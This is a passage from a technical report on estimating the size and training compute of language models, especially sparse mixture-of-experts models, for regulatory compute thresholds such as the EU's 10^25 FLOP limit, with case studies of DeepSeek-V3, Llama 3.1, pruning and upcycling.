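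The calibration also shows which parameter count the test measures. Among the 41 sparse models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Some of the individual results are clearer:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Questions right | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 68.8% | 642 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 45.2% | 21 billion |
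| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 47.0% | 27 billion |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 44.8% | 20 billion |
| Qwen3 32B (dense) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 46.6% | 26 billion |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80 billion | 13 billion | 33.1% | 4 billion |

The Gemma and Qwen pairs are the best evidence because the two models in each pair come from one developer and probably had similar training. In both pairs, the sparse model scored within two points of a dense model with about eight to eleven times as many active parameters. If recall followed active parameters, the fitted line would put these sparse models at only 32–34%.

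Two other studies support the link between recall and size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall rises with the logarithm of size in 16 dense models, and that 28 dense and sparse models follow a similar trend, counting total parameters as the size of the sparse ones. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) used models' recall of fragments of well-known texts to obtain reliable lower bounds on the size of open models.

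The method can fail badly, and it estimated Hunyuan-A13B at a twentieth of its true size. Li excluded some models from the calibration because they refused too many questions or because training after pretraining had damaged their recall. An inspector can't always tell whether a closed model has either problem, so the real uncertainty is larger than the quoted interval. Refusals alone can greatly distort an estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%, largely because the newer model declined to answer far more often. Taken literally, the drop would mean that the successor was 22 times smaller.

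The parameter estimates also depend on the scoring rule. The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) criticised that version in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and Li credits them with finding that its scoring did not match the description. Li has since stopped deducting points for wrong answers and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimates are also poorly calibrated for the largest models, since few open models have more than a trillion parameters.

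Recall can also understate what a model has stored. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), based on 4 million responses from 13 models, found that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts they were tested on but often fail to retrieve them. Some facts are accessible only when the model reasons before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, is an extreme case in Li's data, with an estimated size of 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. On average over 30 models, though, reasoning added only 2.3 points. Recall therefore indicates size mainly because most models retrieve a similar share of what they have stored, and an inspector should test a model with and without reasoning.

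### Two sizes for one model

A sparse model's dense-equivalent size on a test is the size of the dense model that gets the same score. For Jelassi and colleagues' sparse model with 42 million active parameters, this size was more than 420 million parameters on the phone-book task. It would have been much closer to 42 million on the shortest-path task, where accuracy followed active parameters.

The same comparison could reveal whether a closed model is sparse. Suppose such a model answers 65% of Li's questions. The fitted line gives

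N = 10^((0.65 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 370

or 370 billion parameters. Suppose also that its maths scores match those of a recent dense model with 60 billion parameters and similar training. The two estimates differ by a factor of six.

Sparse models usually reason at least as well as dense models with the same number of active parameters, so the maths estimate of 60 billion is a rough upper limit on the active parameters. The recall test puts the total at around 370 billion, about six times as many, so at most about 16% of the parameters are active. That limit is very uncertain. If the maths estimate is accurate to within a factor of two and its error is independent of the recall estimate's, the ratio could be anything from 1.6 to 24, which puts the upper limit on the active share somewhere between 4% and 63%. The model is probably sparse, but these tests are too imprecise to show how sparse.

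The choice between the two sizes also affects the compute estimate. If the inspector knows that the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for 370 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^24 for 60 billion. The EU's threshold lies between these figures. If the model is sparse, the lower figure is closer to the truth, because the recall estimate of 370 billion includes idle experts.

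A dense model can produce the same disagreement. Training on text full of facts, or making more passes over it, can raise recall without adding parameters. Ministral 8B, a dense model, has an estimated size of 23 billion parameters on Li's test, nearly three times its real size. A model that looks up answers on the web could score even higher. Weak training in maths would widen the gap by lowering reasoning scores. Nakamura and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the initial weights could make models with equal loss differ in reasoning, even with the number of experts fixed.

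Li found that newer models scored higher on GPQA Diamond than older models of the same size, by about two points for each month between releases, while recall hardly changed. Estimating a new model's size from an old reasoning baseline can therefore give too high a figure, closer to the estimate from recall, and so hide the model's sparsity. Heavy reasoning training also raises the reasoning estimate, and frequent refusals lower the recall estimate. Similar size estimates from reasoning and recall are therefore poor evidence that a model is dense.

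## The error when compute is inferred without allowing for sparsity

An inspector who infers a sparse model's training compute from that of equally capable dense models overestimates it by a factor equal to the efficiency leverage. This factor has been measured at roughly 3 to 7 for designs with one expert in 32 active, which is enough to make a model that is below a legal compute threshold appear to be above it.

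### The error formula

The simplest dense baseline is the power law from the first section, L = (k / C)^α. A sparse model trained with C operations reaches the loss of a dense model trained with leverage × C, so its loss is

L = (k / (leverage × C))^α

An inspector who assumes that the model is dense solves the first equation for compute and gets

inferred compute = k / L^(1/α) = leverage × C

The constants cancel, so the error is the same whether the baseline is steep or flat. More complicated baselines give the same result as long as loss keeps falling with compute. Taking logarithms turns the factors into a sum:

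log(inferred compute) = log(true compute) + log(leverage) + noise

The noise covers everything else that separates the model from the baseline, such as better training text, newer methods and luck on particular tests. Some of it averages out if the inspector uses many benchmarks. The leverage term doesn't, because a lower loss tends to raise all the scores together. Doubling the number of tests will make the estimate steadier but leave it several times too high.

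If the baseline models are themselves sparse, their leverage enters with the opposite sign:

log(inferred compute) = log(true compute) + log(model's leverage) − log(baseline's leverage) + noise

A dense model has a leverage of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The error is therefore zero only if the model and the baseline have the same leverage.

### False alarms, missed violations and ambiguous cases

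Suppose a developer trains a sparse model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the model has a leverage of 7. Judged against a dense baseline, it would appear to have used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% more than the threshold. At this leverage, any sparse model trained with between 1.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would wrongly appear to exceed the threshold. At a leverage of 3, this range starts at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost exactly what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

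A baseline fitted to sparse models causes the reverse error, underestimating the compute used to train dense models. If the baseline models have a leverage of 7, a dense model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP appears to have used 4.3 × 10^24, and the inspector misses a run at three times the threshold of 10^25. Dense models trained with up to 7 × 10^25 FLOP would pass this check, as would those trained with up to 7 × 10^24 under a treaty limit of 10^24.

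The third case arises even when the inspector knows that the model is sparse. Suppose its scores correspond to a dense-equivalent compute of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer may have used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at a leverage of 7, or 8 × 10^24 at a leverage of 3. If the developer used the higher amount but declares the lower one, the declaration understates the compute 2.3-fold and is still consistent with the scores. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so this understatement would not change the model's legal status. It could change the status of a sparse model with a dense-equivalent compute between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, because the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

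A regulator could reduce false alarms by tolerating larger discrepancies. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider's two declared estimates, one from hardware and one from parameters, are implausibly far apart if they differ by more than a factor of ten. If the regulator applied the same tolerance to estimates from test scores, a sparse model with a leverage of 7 would pass, at least if there were no noise. But the developer of a dense model could also pass after declaring little more than a tenth of the model's true training compute.

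### The error in benchmark points

Benchmark scores rise by a number of points each time compute is multiplied, so an estimate of compute can be far off even when the difference in scores is modest. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models from many developers and found that each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and about 17 on MATH Level 5 (difficult competition problems). The GPQA Diamond trend starts at about 10^24 FLOP, below which most models did little better than guessing. The MATH trend is much noisier.

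Multiplying these slopes by log₁₀(leverage) gives the number of points that sparsity adds. On GPQA Diamond, a leverage of 3 (log₁₀ = 0.48) adds about 6 points, and a leverage of 7 (log₁₀ = 0.85) adds about 10. Other sources of error matter just as much, because at this slope a model that scores four points higher than expected for any reason appears to have used 2.2 times its true compute.

Both benchmarks are now too easy to separate the leading models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

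score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the scores together yields one capability value per model and one difficulty value per benchmark, so two models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute within three families of Meta's dense models, where the models of each family share a training recipe:

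capability = κ × ln(compute) + b

The slope κ averaged 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 units. Epoch AI rescales these units for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 index points. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 9 ECI points.

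| Measure | Points per tenfold compute | Advantage at leverage 3 | Advantage at leverage 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| MATH Level 5 | 17 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 9 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

The figure of 9 is uncertain. The slopes of the three families range from 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the lowest belongs to the newest family, Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues can't explain why and trust that slope less. Epoch AI's more recent scores also give Llama 3.1 a low slope. The 8B model has an ECI of 115.4, the 70B model 125.5 and the 405B model 129.0, or about 8 points per tenfold increase over the whole range but only 4.5 between the two largest. A lead of four points implies 2.8 times the compute if the slope is 9, but nearly 8 times if it is 4.5. The estimate of 9 also comes entirely from models released in 2023 and 2024, because a later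 estimate would need a family of models with one recipe and published compute.

### How Epoch AI infers compute from scores

For a January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other developers, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of 11 important models for which it had no figures, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It left these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of the others.

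Epoch AI's procedure starts with scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. Its estimate is the median over all available benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It excludes reasoning models such as o1. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because that model came out later than the others and the procedure would have overestimated its compute.

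Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta had used the same relation in the forward direction to predict the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fitting a line from compute to the probability that models assign to the correct answer, then an S-shaped curve from that probability to accuracy. The line was fitted only to models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, and the forecast was slightly too low. But Meta was predicting its own next model from models with the same training text and design, whereas Epoch AI has to apply the relation from one developer's models to another's.

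The method as described has no term for architecture. Restricting the fit to efficient models may help a little, since sparse models easily qualify and any that are included raise the baseline's leverage above 1. But if a dense model and a sparse model have the same scores, the procedure treats them identically.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The last three rows of the table come from a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

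| Model left out | Design | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | Sparse | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | Dense | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Dense | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dense | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Dense | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
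| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the table was for DeepSeek-V2, the only sparse model, whose compute was estimated at 4.6 times the true figure. That error is in the middle of the range that leverage would predict. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024). The short formula confirms the true figure of 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Some estimates for the dense models were too high and others too low, with an average overestimate of about 18%. One sparse model is weak evidence that sparsity caused the larger error, because the estimate for one dense model was 3.2 times too high.

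These errors give a rough idea of how often an inspector would go wrong. If the noise is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and stays within a factor of five 95% of the time, the chance that an estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP is as follows.

| Model | Baseline | Expected estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 × 10^24 | Dense | 2 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| Sparse with leverage 3, 2 × 10^24 | Dense | 6 × 10^24 | 27% |
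| Sparse with leverage 7, 2 × 10^24 | Dense | 1.4 × 10^25 | 66% |
| Dense, 3 × 10^25 | Dense | 3 × 10^25 | 91% |
| Dense, 3 × 10^25 | Sparse with leverage 7 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 15% |

The method is noisy but useful when the baseline matches. With the wrong baseline, it flags most of the compliant developers in the third row and misses most of the non-compliant ones in the last row.

Published estimates may contain the same error. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6 × 10^25. Neither developer has disclosed its model's design, but if both models were sparse, with a leverage of 3 to 7 over the baseline, the true figures would be between about 5 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a clearer case, because Google has said that it is a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI's estimate for it is 1.6 × 10^25,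 which a leverage of only 1.6 would reduce to the threshold.

Training spending is a useful check on a compute estimate from scores because it doesn't depend on leverage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP from a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, a sparse model's lower chip utilisation would reduce the compute that a given sum buys.

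Epoch AI also warns against using compute figures inferred from benchmarks in studies of how benchmarks relate to compute. The same warning applies to a regulator's baseline. If the regulator added GPT-4o to it at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the new point would lie on the old curve by construction. The curve would look better supported, but the point would add no information and would carry over any error caused by sparsity.

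### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B allow a direct test, because their developers published both the designs and the training details. Llama, which is dense, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula, so Llama used 11.5 times as much compute. More detailed counts for both models reduce the ratio to 10.7. Meta chose Llama's size to make good use of its compute budget, and its scaling law recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, so a poor choice of size doesn't explain the gap.

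The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two base models, meaning the models as they were after pretraining, under the same test settings.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
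| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 72.5 | 90.1 |

The Pile is a public collection of mostly English text. Measuring loss per byte makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens. V3's loss is 1.1% higher than Llama's. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 from the first section, that difference corresponds to about 25% in compute, so V3's dense-equivalent compute would be about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the compute used in its pretraining.

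The finished chat models are further apart. V3 scores 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 51.1%. On the ECI, V3 has 133.1 and Llama 129.0. An inspector who used Llama as the reference and the slopes given above would arrive at very different estimates from these measures:

| Measure | V3's dense-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3's pretraining compute | Left over after leverage 7 | Left over after leverage 3 |
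|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Models treated as equal | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| ECI | 1.1 × 10^26 | 33 | 4.8 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.8 × 10^26 | 53 | 7.6 | 18 |

If the two models are treated as equally capable, a leverage of 3 explains 45% of the compute gap on a logarithmic scale, and a leverage of 7 explains 80%. Something else must then have reduced V3's compute by a further factor of 1.6 to 3.8. The unexplained factor is much larger for the chat models, but it is also much more uncertain. The 90% interval for V3's index score runs from 128.6 to 135.6, which corresponds to a sixfold range in compute, and it overlaps with Llama's interval.

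Even the most favourable measure gives nearly a tenfold discrepancy, and the other three exceed the tenfold tolerance discussed above. A regulator who applied that tolerance with Llama as the reference would probably have investigated a developer that had reported its compute correctly.

Much of the remainder depends on the choice of Llama. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out two months after Llama and has an almost identical ECI of 129.1, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Llama's. Qwen probably matches Llama with less compute because its developers trained it on more text that resembled the tests, and it does beat Llama on mathematics. Sparsity can't explain any of the gap, since both models are dense. Lower loss can't explain it either, since Qwen's loss on the Pile is 0.638, far above Llama's.

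With Qwen as the reference, V3's ECI suggests a dense-equivalent compute of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6.8 times the true figure. A leverage of 7 would account for the whole difference. On GPQA Diamond the factor is still 17, a third of what it was with Llama. Changing the dense reference therefore changes the estimate by as much as a typical leverage does.

### What else could explain the gap

V3's leverage may be higher than 7. In the untested extrapolations from Ling-mini-beta to V3's scale, two of the fitted laws gave 9 and 14, which would account for most or all of the 11.5-fold gap, but a third law gave less than 7.

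General progress in training methods is another possible explanation for the gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although the estimates from their three model families range from no improvement to a factor of 50. V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1, and at a sixfold yearly rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.1 in that time. Together with a leverage of 5.5, this would explain the gap exactly. But the two factors overlap, because the yearly estimate covers every kind of improvement, including the spread of sparse models.

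The scores also suggest differences in training text. According to the previous section, sparse models tend to do relatively well on facts and relatively badly on mathematics. V3 is level with Llama on facts and well ahead on mathematics and code, the opposite of what sparsity alone would produce. Its lead of almost 18 points on Chinese exams must be due in large part to the amount of Chinese text in its training data, since only 8% of Llama's training tokens were multilingual.

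In an experiment at the end of pretraining, Meta gave Llama 3 8B a small amount of extra training on the practice problems of two mathematics benchmarks. This took almost no compute but raised scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The gain for the 405B model was negligible, so compute estimates based on test scores may be easier to distort for small models than for large ones. Meta says it left such practice problems out of the final training data.

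Two of DeepSeek's techniques also contributed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes experiments on a sparse model with 229 billion parameters. Training it to predict the token after next as well as the next one raised its HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, but lowered its loss on the Pile only from 0.658 to 0.657. An inspector using HumanEval would therefore infer considerably more compute for a model with practically the same loss. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek's method of balancing the experts gave a loss of 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a conventional balancing loss. With the exponent of 0.05, that reduction is equivalent to using about 13% more compute. However, MMLU scores fell by about a point in both experiments.

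The chat model also benefited from a form of distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and an internal version of its reasoning model R1 generated those for mathematics, code and logic. This probably explains part of V3's lead on GPQA Diamond and the ECI, but it can't explain the base model's results, because the fine-tuning came later.

The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out the compute used to generate such examples. That amount was probably small. If a model of V3's size had written 100 answers of 10,000 tokens for each of the 1.5 million examples, it would have used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* raises the harder question of whether a model's total should also include the training of the larger model that wrote its data.

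Some of the gap may come from the measurements. DeepSeek tested the base models itself, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks than other developers do. Llama is also open-weight, so this would affect the gap only if DeepSeek had optimised harder than Meta.

These explanations can account for the gap without hidden compute. The declared chip-hours also fit the declared total, and even at full 16-bit peak speed they could have delivered only a quarter of Llama's compute. This only checks consistency, because DeepSeek reported both figures. Test scores can't rule out an undisclosed training run, but V3's scores give no particular reason to suspect one.

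### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The error formula covers pretraining only. DeepSeek made R1 by applying further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to V3's base model, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) explains. R1 has an ECI of 139.7, which is 6.6 points higher than V3's. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that difference would correspond to 5.4 times V3's compute, but the estimates Scher and colleagues use put the real increase at about a third. Leverage doesn't contribute to this discrepancy, because both models have the same experts and the same pretraining.

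An inspector can also make the opposite error and underestimate compute. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, an inspector who correctly estimated only the pretraining compute would report half the total. This error grows as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On a baseline of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a rise of 14 points would mean 36 times more compute every year. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs outside China was actually growing 4.8-fold a year.

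## Finding out how sparse a model is and what it was built from

An inspector needs to know how sparse a model is to correct a compute estimate for sparsity. If the developer has published the weights, a short text file contains most of this information, though it doesn't show how long the training lasted or whether someone altered the model afterwards. For a closed model, the inspector has to rely on outward signs such as speed and price, which are consistent with a very wide range of designs.

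### Reading a configuration file

Developers publish open weights with a configuration file that other people's software uses to assemble the model. The example values below come from a copy of the file for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_hidden_layers | 61 | Layers |
| hidden_size | 7,168 | Length of the list of numbers for each token |
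| n_routed_experts | 384 | Experts per layer from which the router chooses |
| num_experts_per_tok | 6 | Experts chosen for each token |
| n_shared_experts | 1 | Experts that process every token |
| moe_intermediate_size | 3,072 | Width of one expert |

Experts in current models usually have three weight matrices, one more than in the simplified layer of the first section. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write out the arithmetic. Two matrices each turn the token's list into one as long as the expert is wide, the expert multiplies the two results together, and the third matrix converts the product back. One expert in V4-Pro therefore has

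3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66.1 million parameters

Calculating the size of the attention layers requires more fields, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists. The query part shrinks each token to 1,536 numbers and expands it to 128 heads of 512, which uses 112 million parameters per layer. Keys and values add about 4 million. For the output part, according to an architecture note titled *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model divides the heads' outputs into 16 groups, reduces each group to 1,024 numbers and converts the combined 16,384 back to 7,168. This adds another 185 million, bringing attention to about 300 million parameters per layer. If the vocabulary is the same size as DeepSeek-V3's, the parameters of the whole model add up as follows.

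| Part | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Embedding and output layers | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Whole model | 1,572 | 49 |

vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, so the calculation works. The activation ratio is 6 out of 384, or 1.6%, while the active share of parameters is 3.1%. An ordinary feed-forward network would be four times the hidden size, or 28,672 units wide, which makes the granularity 28,672 / 3,072, or 9.3. With these values, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a leverage of about 8.5 at 10^22 FLOP.

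Other models need changes to the sum, most of them small. In the Hugging Face copy of the file for GLM-5, a Chinese open model, one field makes the first three layers dense. MaxText's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* describes a setting that puts experts only in every second or third layer. Kimi K3 needs a bigger change. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts in each of 92 sparse layers, with the same hidden size and expert width as V4-Pro. The usual calculation gives 5.4 trillion parameters for the experts alone, but the stated total is 2.8 trillion. K3 compresses each token to 3,584 numbers before the experts process it, which halves the size of every expert. An inspector should always compare the sum with the stated total or the size of the weight files.

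### What the files don't prove

Neither the configuration file nor the weights include the number of training tokens. V4-Pro would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens, so an inspector needs the developer's documentation, in addition to the model's files, to tell which side of the threshold it is on. For GLM-5, the note *glm 5* gives 28.5 trillion tokens and 40 billion active parameters, which works out to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

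The files are also weak evidence of how many experts each token used during training. The number of experts and their width determine the shapes of the weight matrices, so a false value would stop the model from loading. The number chosen per token is mostly a setting. FriendliAI's *Why top-k = 4 is reasonable* explains that the company, which runs models for customers, republished V4-Pro with the same weights but reduced this setting from six to four. Someone who relied on the new file would calculate about 40 billion active parameters and underestimate the training compute by 17%.

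FriendliAI did the same to the smaller V4-Flash, whose active parameters fell from about 13 billion to 11 billion. FriendliAI's *What is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E?* reports no retraining and no loss of accuracy. The original weights did contain one clue to the number of active experts, because some layers choose experts from a fixed table that lists six for every word in the vocabulary. FriendliAI had to cut this table to four columns. A developer could also have changed the number of active experts partway through training, and the finished files would show only the last value.

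Copies of a model's configuration file can differ from the original by accident. In *why the config.json is different from official GLM 5.2?*, luchangli03 asked about a converted copy of GLM 5.2, and the copy's publisher replied that the export software had rewritten a few fields. Inspectors should therefore get the file from the model's developer.

### Expert pruning

Idle experts take up memory, so people who run sparse models often delete some of them, which is called expert pruning. Software passes sample text through the trained model, scores each expert by its contribution to the output and removes the lowest-scoring ones. The router then chooses among the rest. Many recent studies build on the scoring method REAP, from *REAP the Experts* (2025). Tseng, Kaul and colleagues object in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) that REAP scores experts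 one at a time, although they work in combination. Their method includes the interactions between experts, and it helped most when they removed many experts.

Suppose someone deletes half of V4-Pro's experts. The total parameter count falls from about 1.6 trillion to 800 billion, and the activation ratio doubles to 3.1%. Each token still uses six routed experts, so the active parameters stay at 49 billion and the short formula still gives the right training compute. But the model now looks less sparse than the one the developer trained, so the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a leverage of 6.6 instead of 8.5. An inspector who used that leverage to convert dense-equivalent compute into actual compute would get a figure more than a quarter too high.

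Any loss of capability pushes the estimate the other way, and benchmarks may not show how much was lost. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested compressed models on a web-hosting company's tasks, such as writing marketing emails in several languages. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters kept 93.6% of its quality at generating text when they deleted a quarter of its experts, but only 62.5% when they merged those experts into others. The two versions scored within a point of each other on academic benchmarks, so compute estimates based on those scores would be nearly the same for both.

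Pruning inside the experts does affect the operation count. Zhou and colleagues removed individual neurons, the units that make up an expert's width. Six models kept 91–98% of their average performance after losing a quarter of these neurons. The same cut to V4-Pro's routed experts would reduce its active parameters to about 42 billion, and the short formula would then understate the training compute by 12%. This method leaves experts of unequal width, which is unusual enough to reveal the pruning. Removing whole experts is harder to notice, because a model with 192 whole experts looks like an ordinary design. If the original model is public, though, an inspector can compare the two, because the remaining experts keep their weights.

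### Upcycling a dense model

Pruning removes part of a finished sparse model, whereas upcycling builds a sparse model from a finished dense one. The developer keeps the dense model's attention layers and embeddings, replaces each feed-forward network with several copies of itself, and adds a new router with random weights. Training then continues on more text. At first all the experts are the same network E, and since the router's weights add up to 1, the layer's output is

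y = Σ gᵢ · E(h) = E(h)

which is exactly what the dense layer would produce. The experts become different only as the router sends them different tokens.

Suppose the dense model has 70 billion parameters, 56 billion of them in its feed-forward networks, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer makes eight copies of each feed-forward network, and the router sends each token to two of them. The new model has 462 billion total parameters and 126 billion active ones. Training it on 5 trillion more tokens takes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

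Training the sparse design on all 20 trillion tokens from the start would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Upcycling saves a third of that, or three quarters if the dense model already existed for another purpose. The upcycled model may well be weaker than one trained from scratch, because its experts have had only 5 trillion tokens to specialise. Zoubeirou a Mayaki cites work on scaling laws by Liew and colleagues, which found that the performance of upcycled models remains predictable. But the scaling laws for sparse models trained from scratch, and the leverage figures taken from them, don't automatically apply to upcycled models.

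An upcycled model's experts may still resemble one another. Suppose each expert consists of the original network's weights plus a change r times as large, and the changes are unrelated to each other and to the original. The cosine similarity between two experts, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, is then

1 / (1 + r²)

The similarity is 0.8 if the changes are half as large as the original weights, and 0.2 if they are twice as large. Experts that started from separate random weights should have a similarity close to zero. A developer could hide the resemblance by shuffling the neurons within each expert, which doesn't affect the output. *RouteMark* (2025) notes that methods that compare weight statistics are highly sensitive to such reordering, and proposes identifying experts by how the router uses them.

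The attention layers are probably better to compare, since upcycling carries them over whole. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes several ways of tracing a model's descent from its weights, including by signatures of the attention weights that survive such rearrangements. The method in *modelDNA* (2026) reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, or around 1–2% of its weights if each is stored in 16 bits. When a model is an average of several others, the method can also recover the proportions by finding the mixture of candidate parents that best fits the sampled weights. Inspectors would often need such tools, because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. But all these comparisons require a candidate parent, and a developer may never have released the dense model it started from.

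For a closed model, an inspector can compare only outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) does this with 250 runs per model and treats the results as leads for closer analysis. Similar outputs don't show how much compute to count, because a distilled model may resemble its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights, and the EU's rules exclude the teacher's training compute.

### Counting the compute behind inherited weights

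The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce inherited weights, whether a provider uses them as a starting point, merges them or averages them. The developer in the upcycling example would therefore have to declare 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Declaring only the second training run would give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Treaties may be stricter about upcycling. MIRI's draft would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and the second run uses 38 times that amount.

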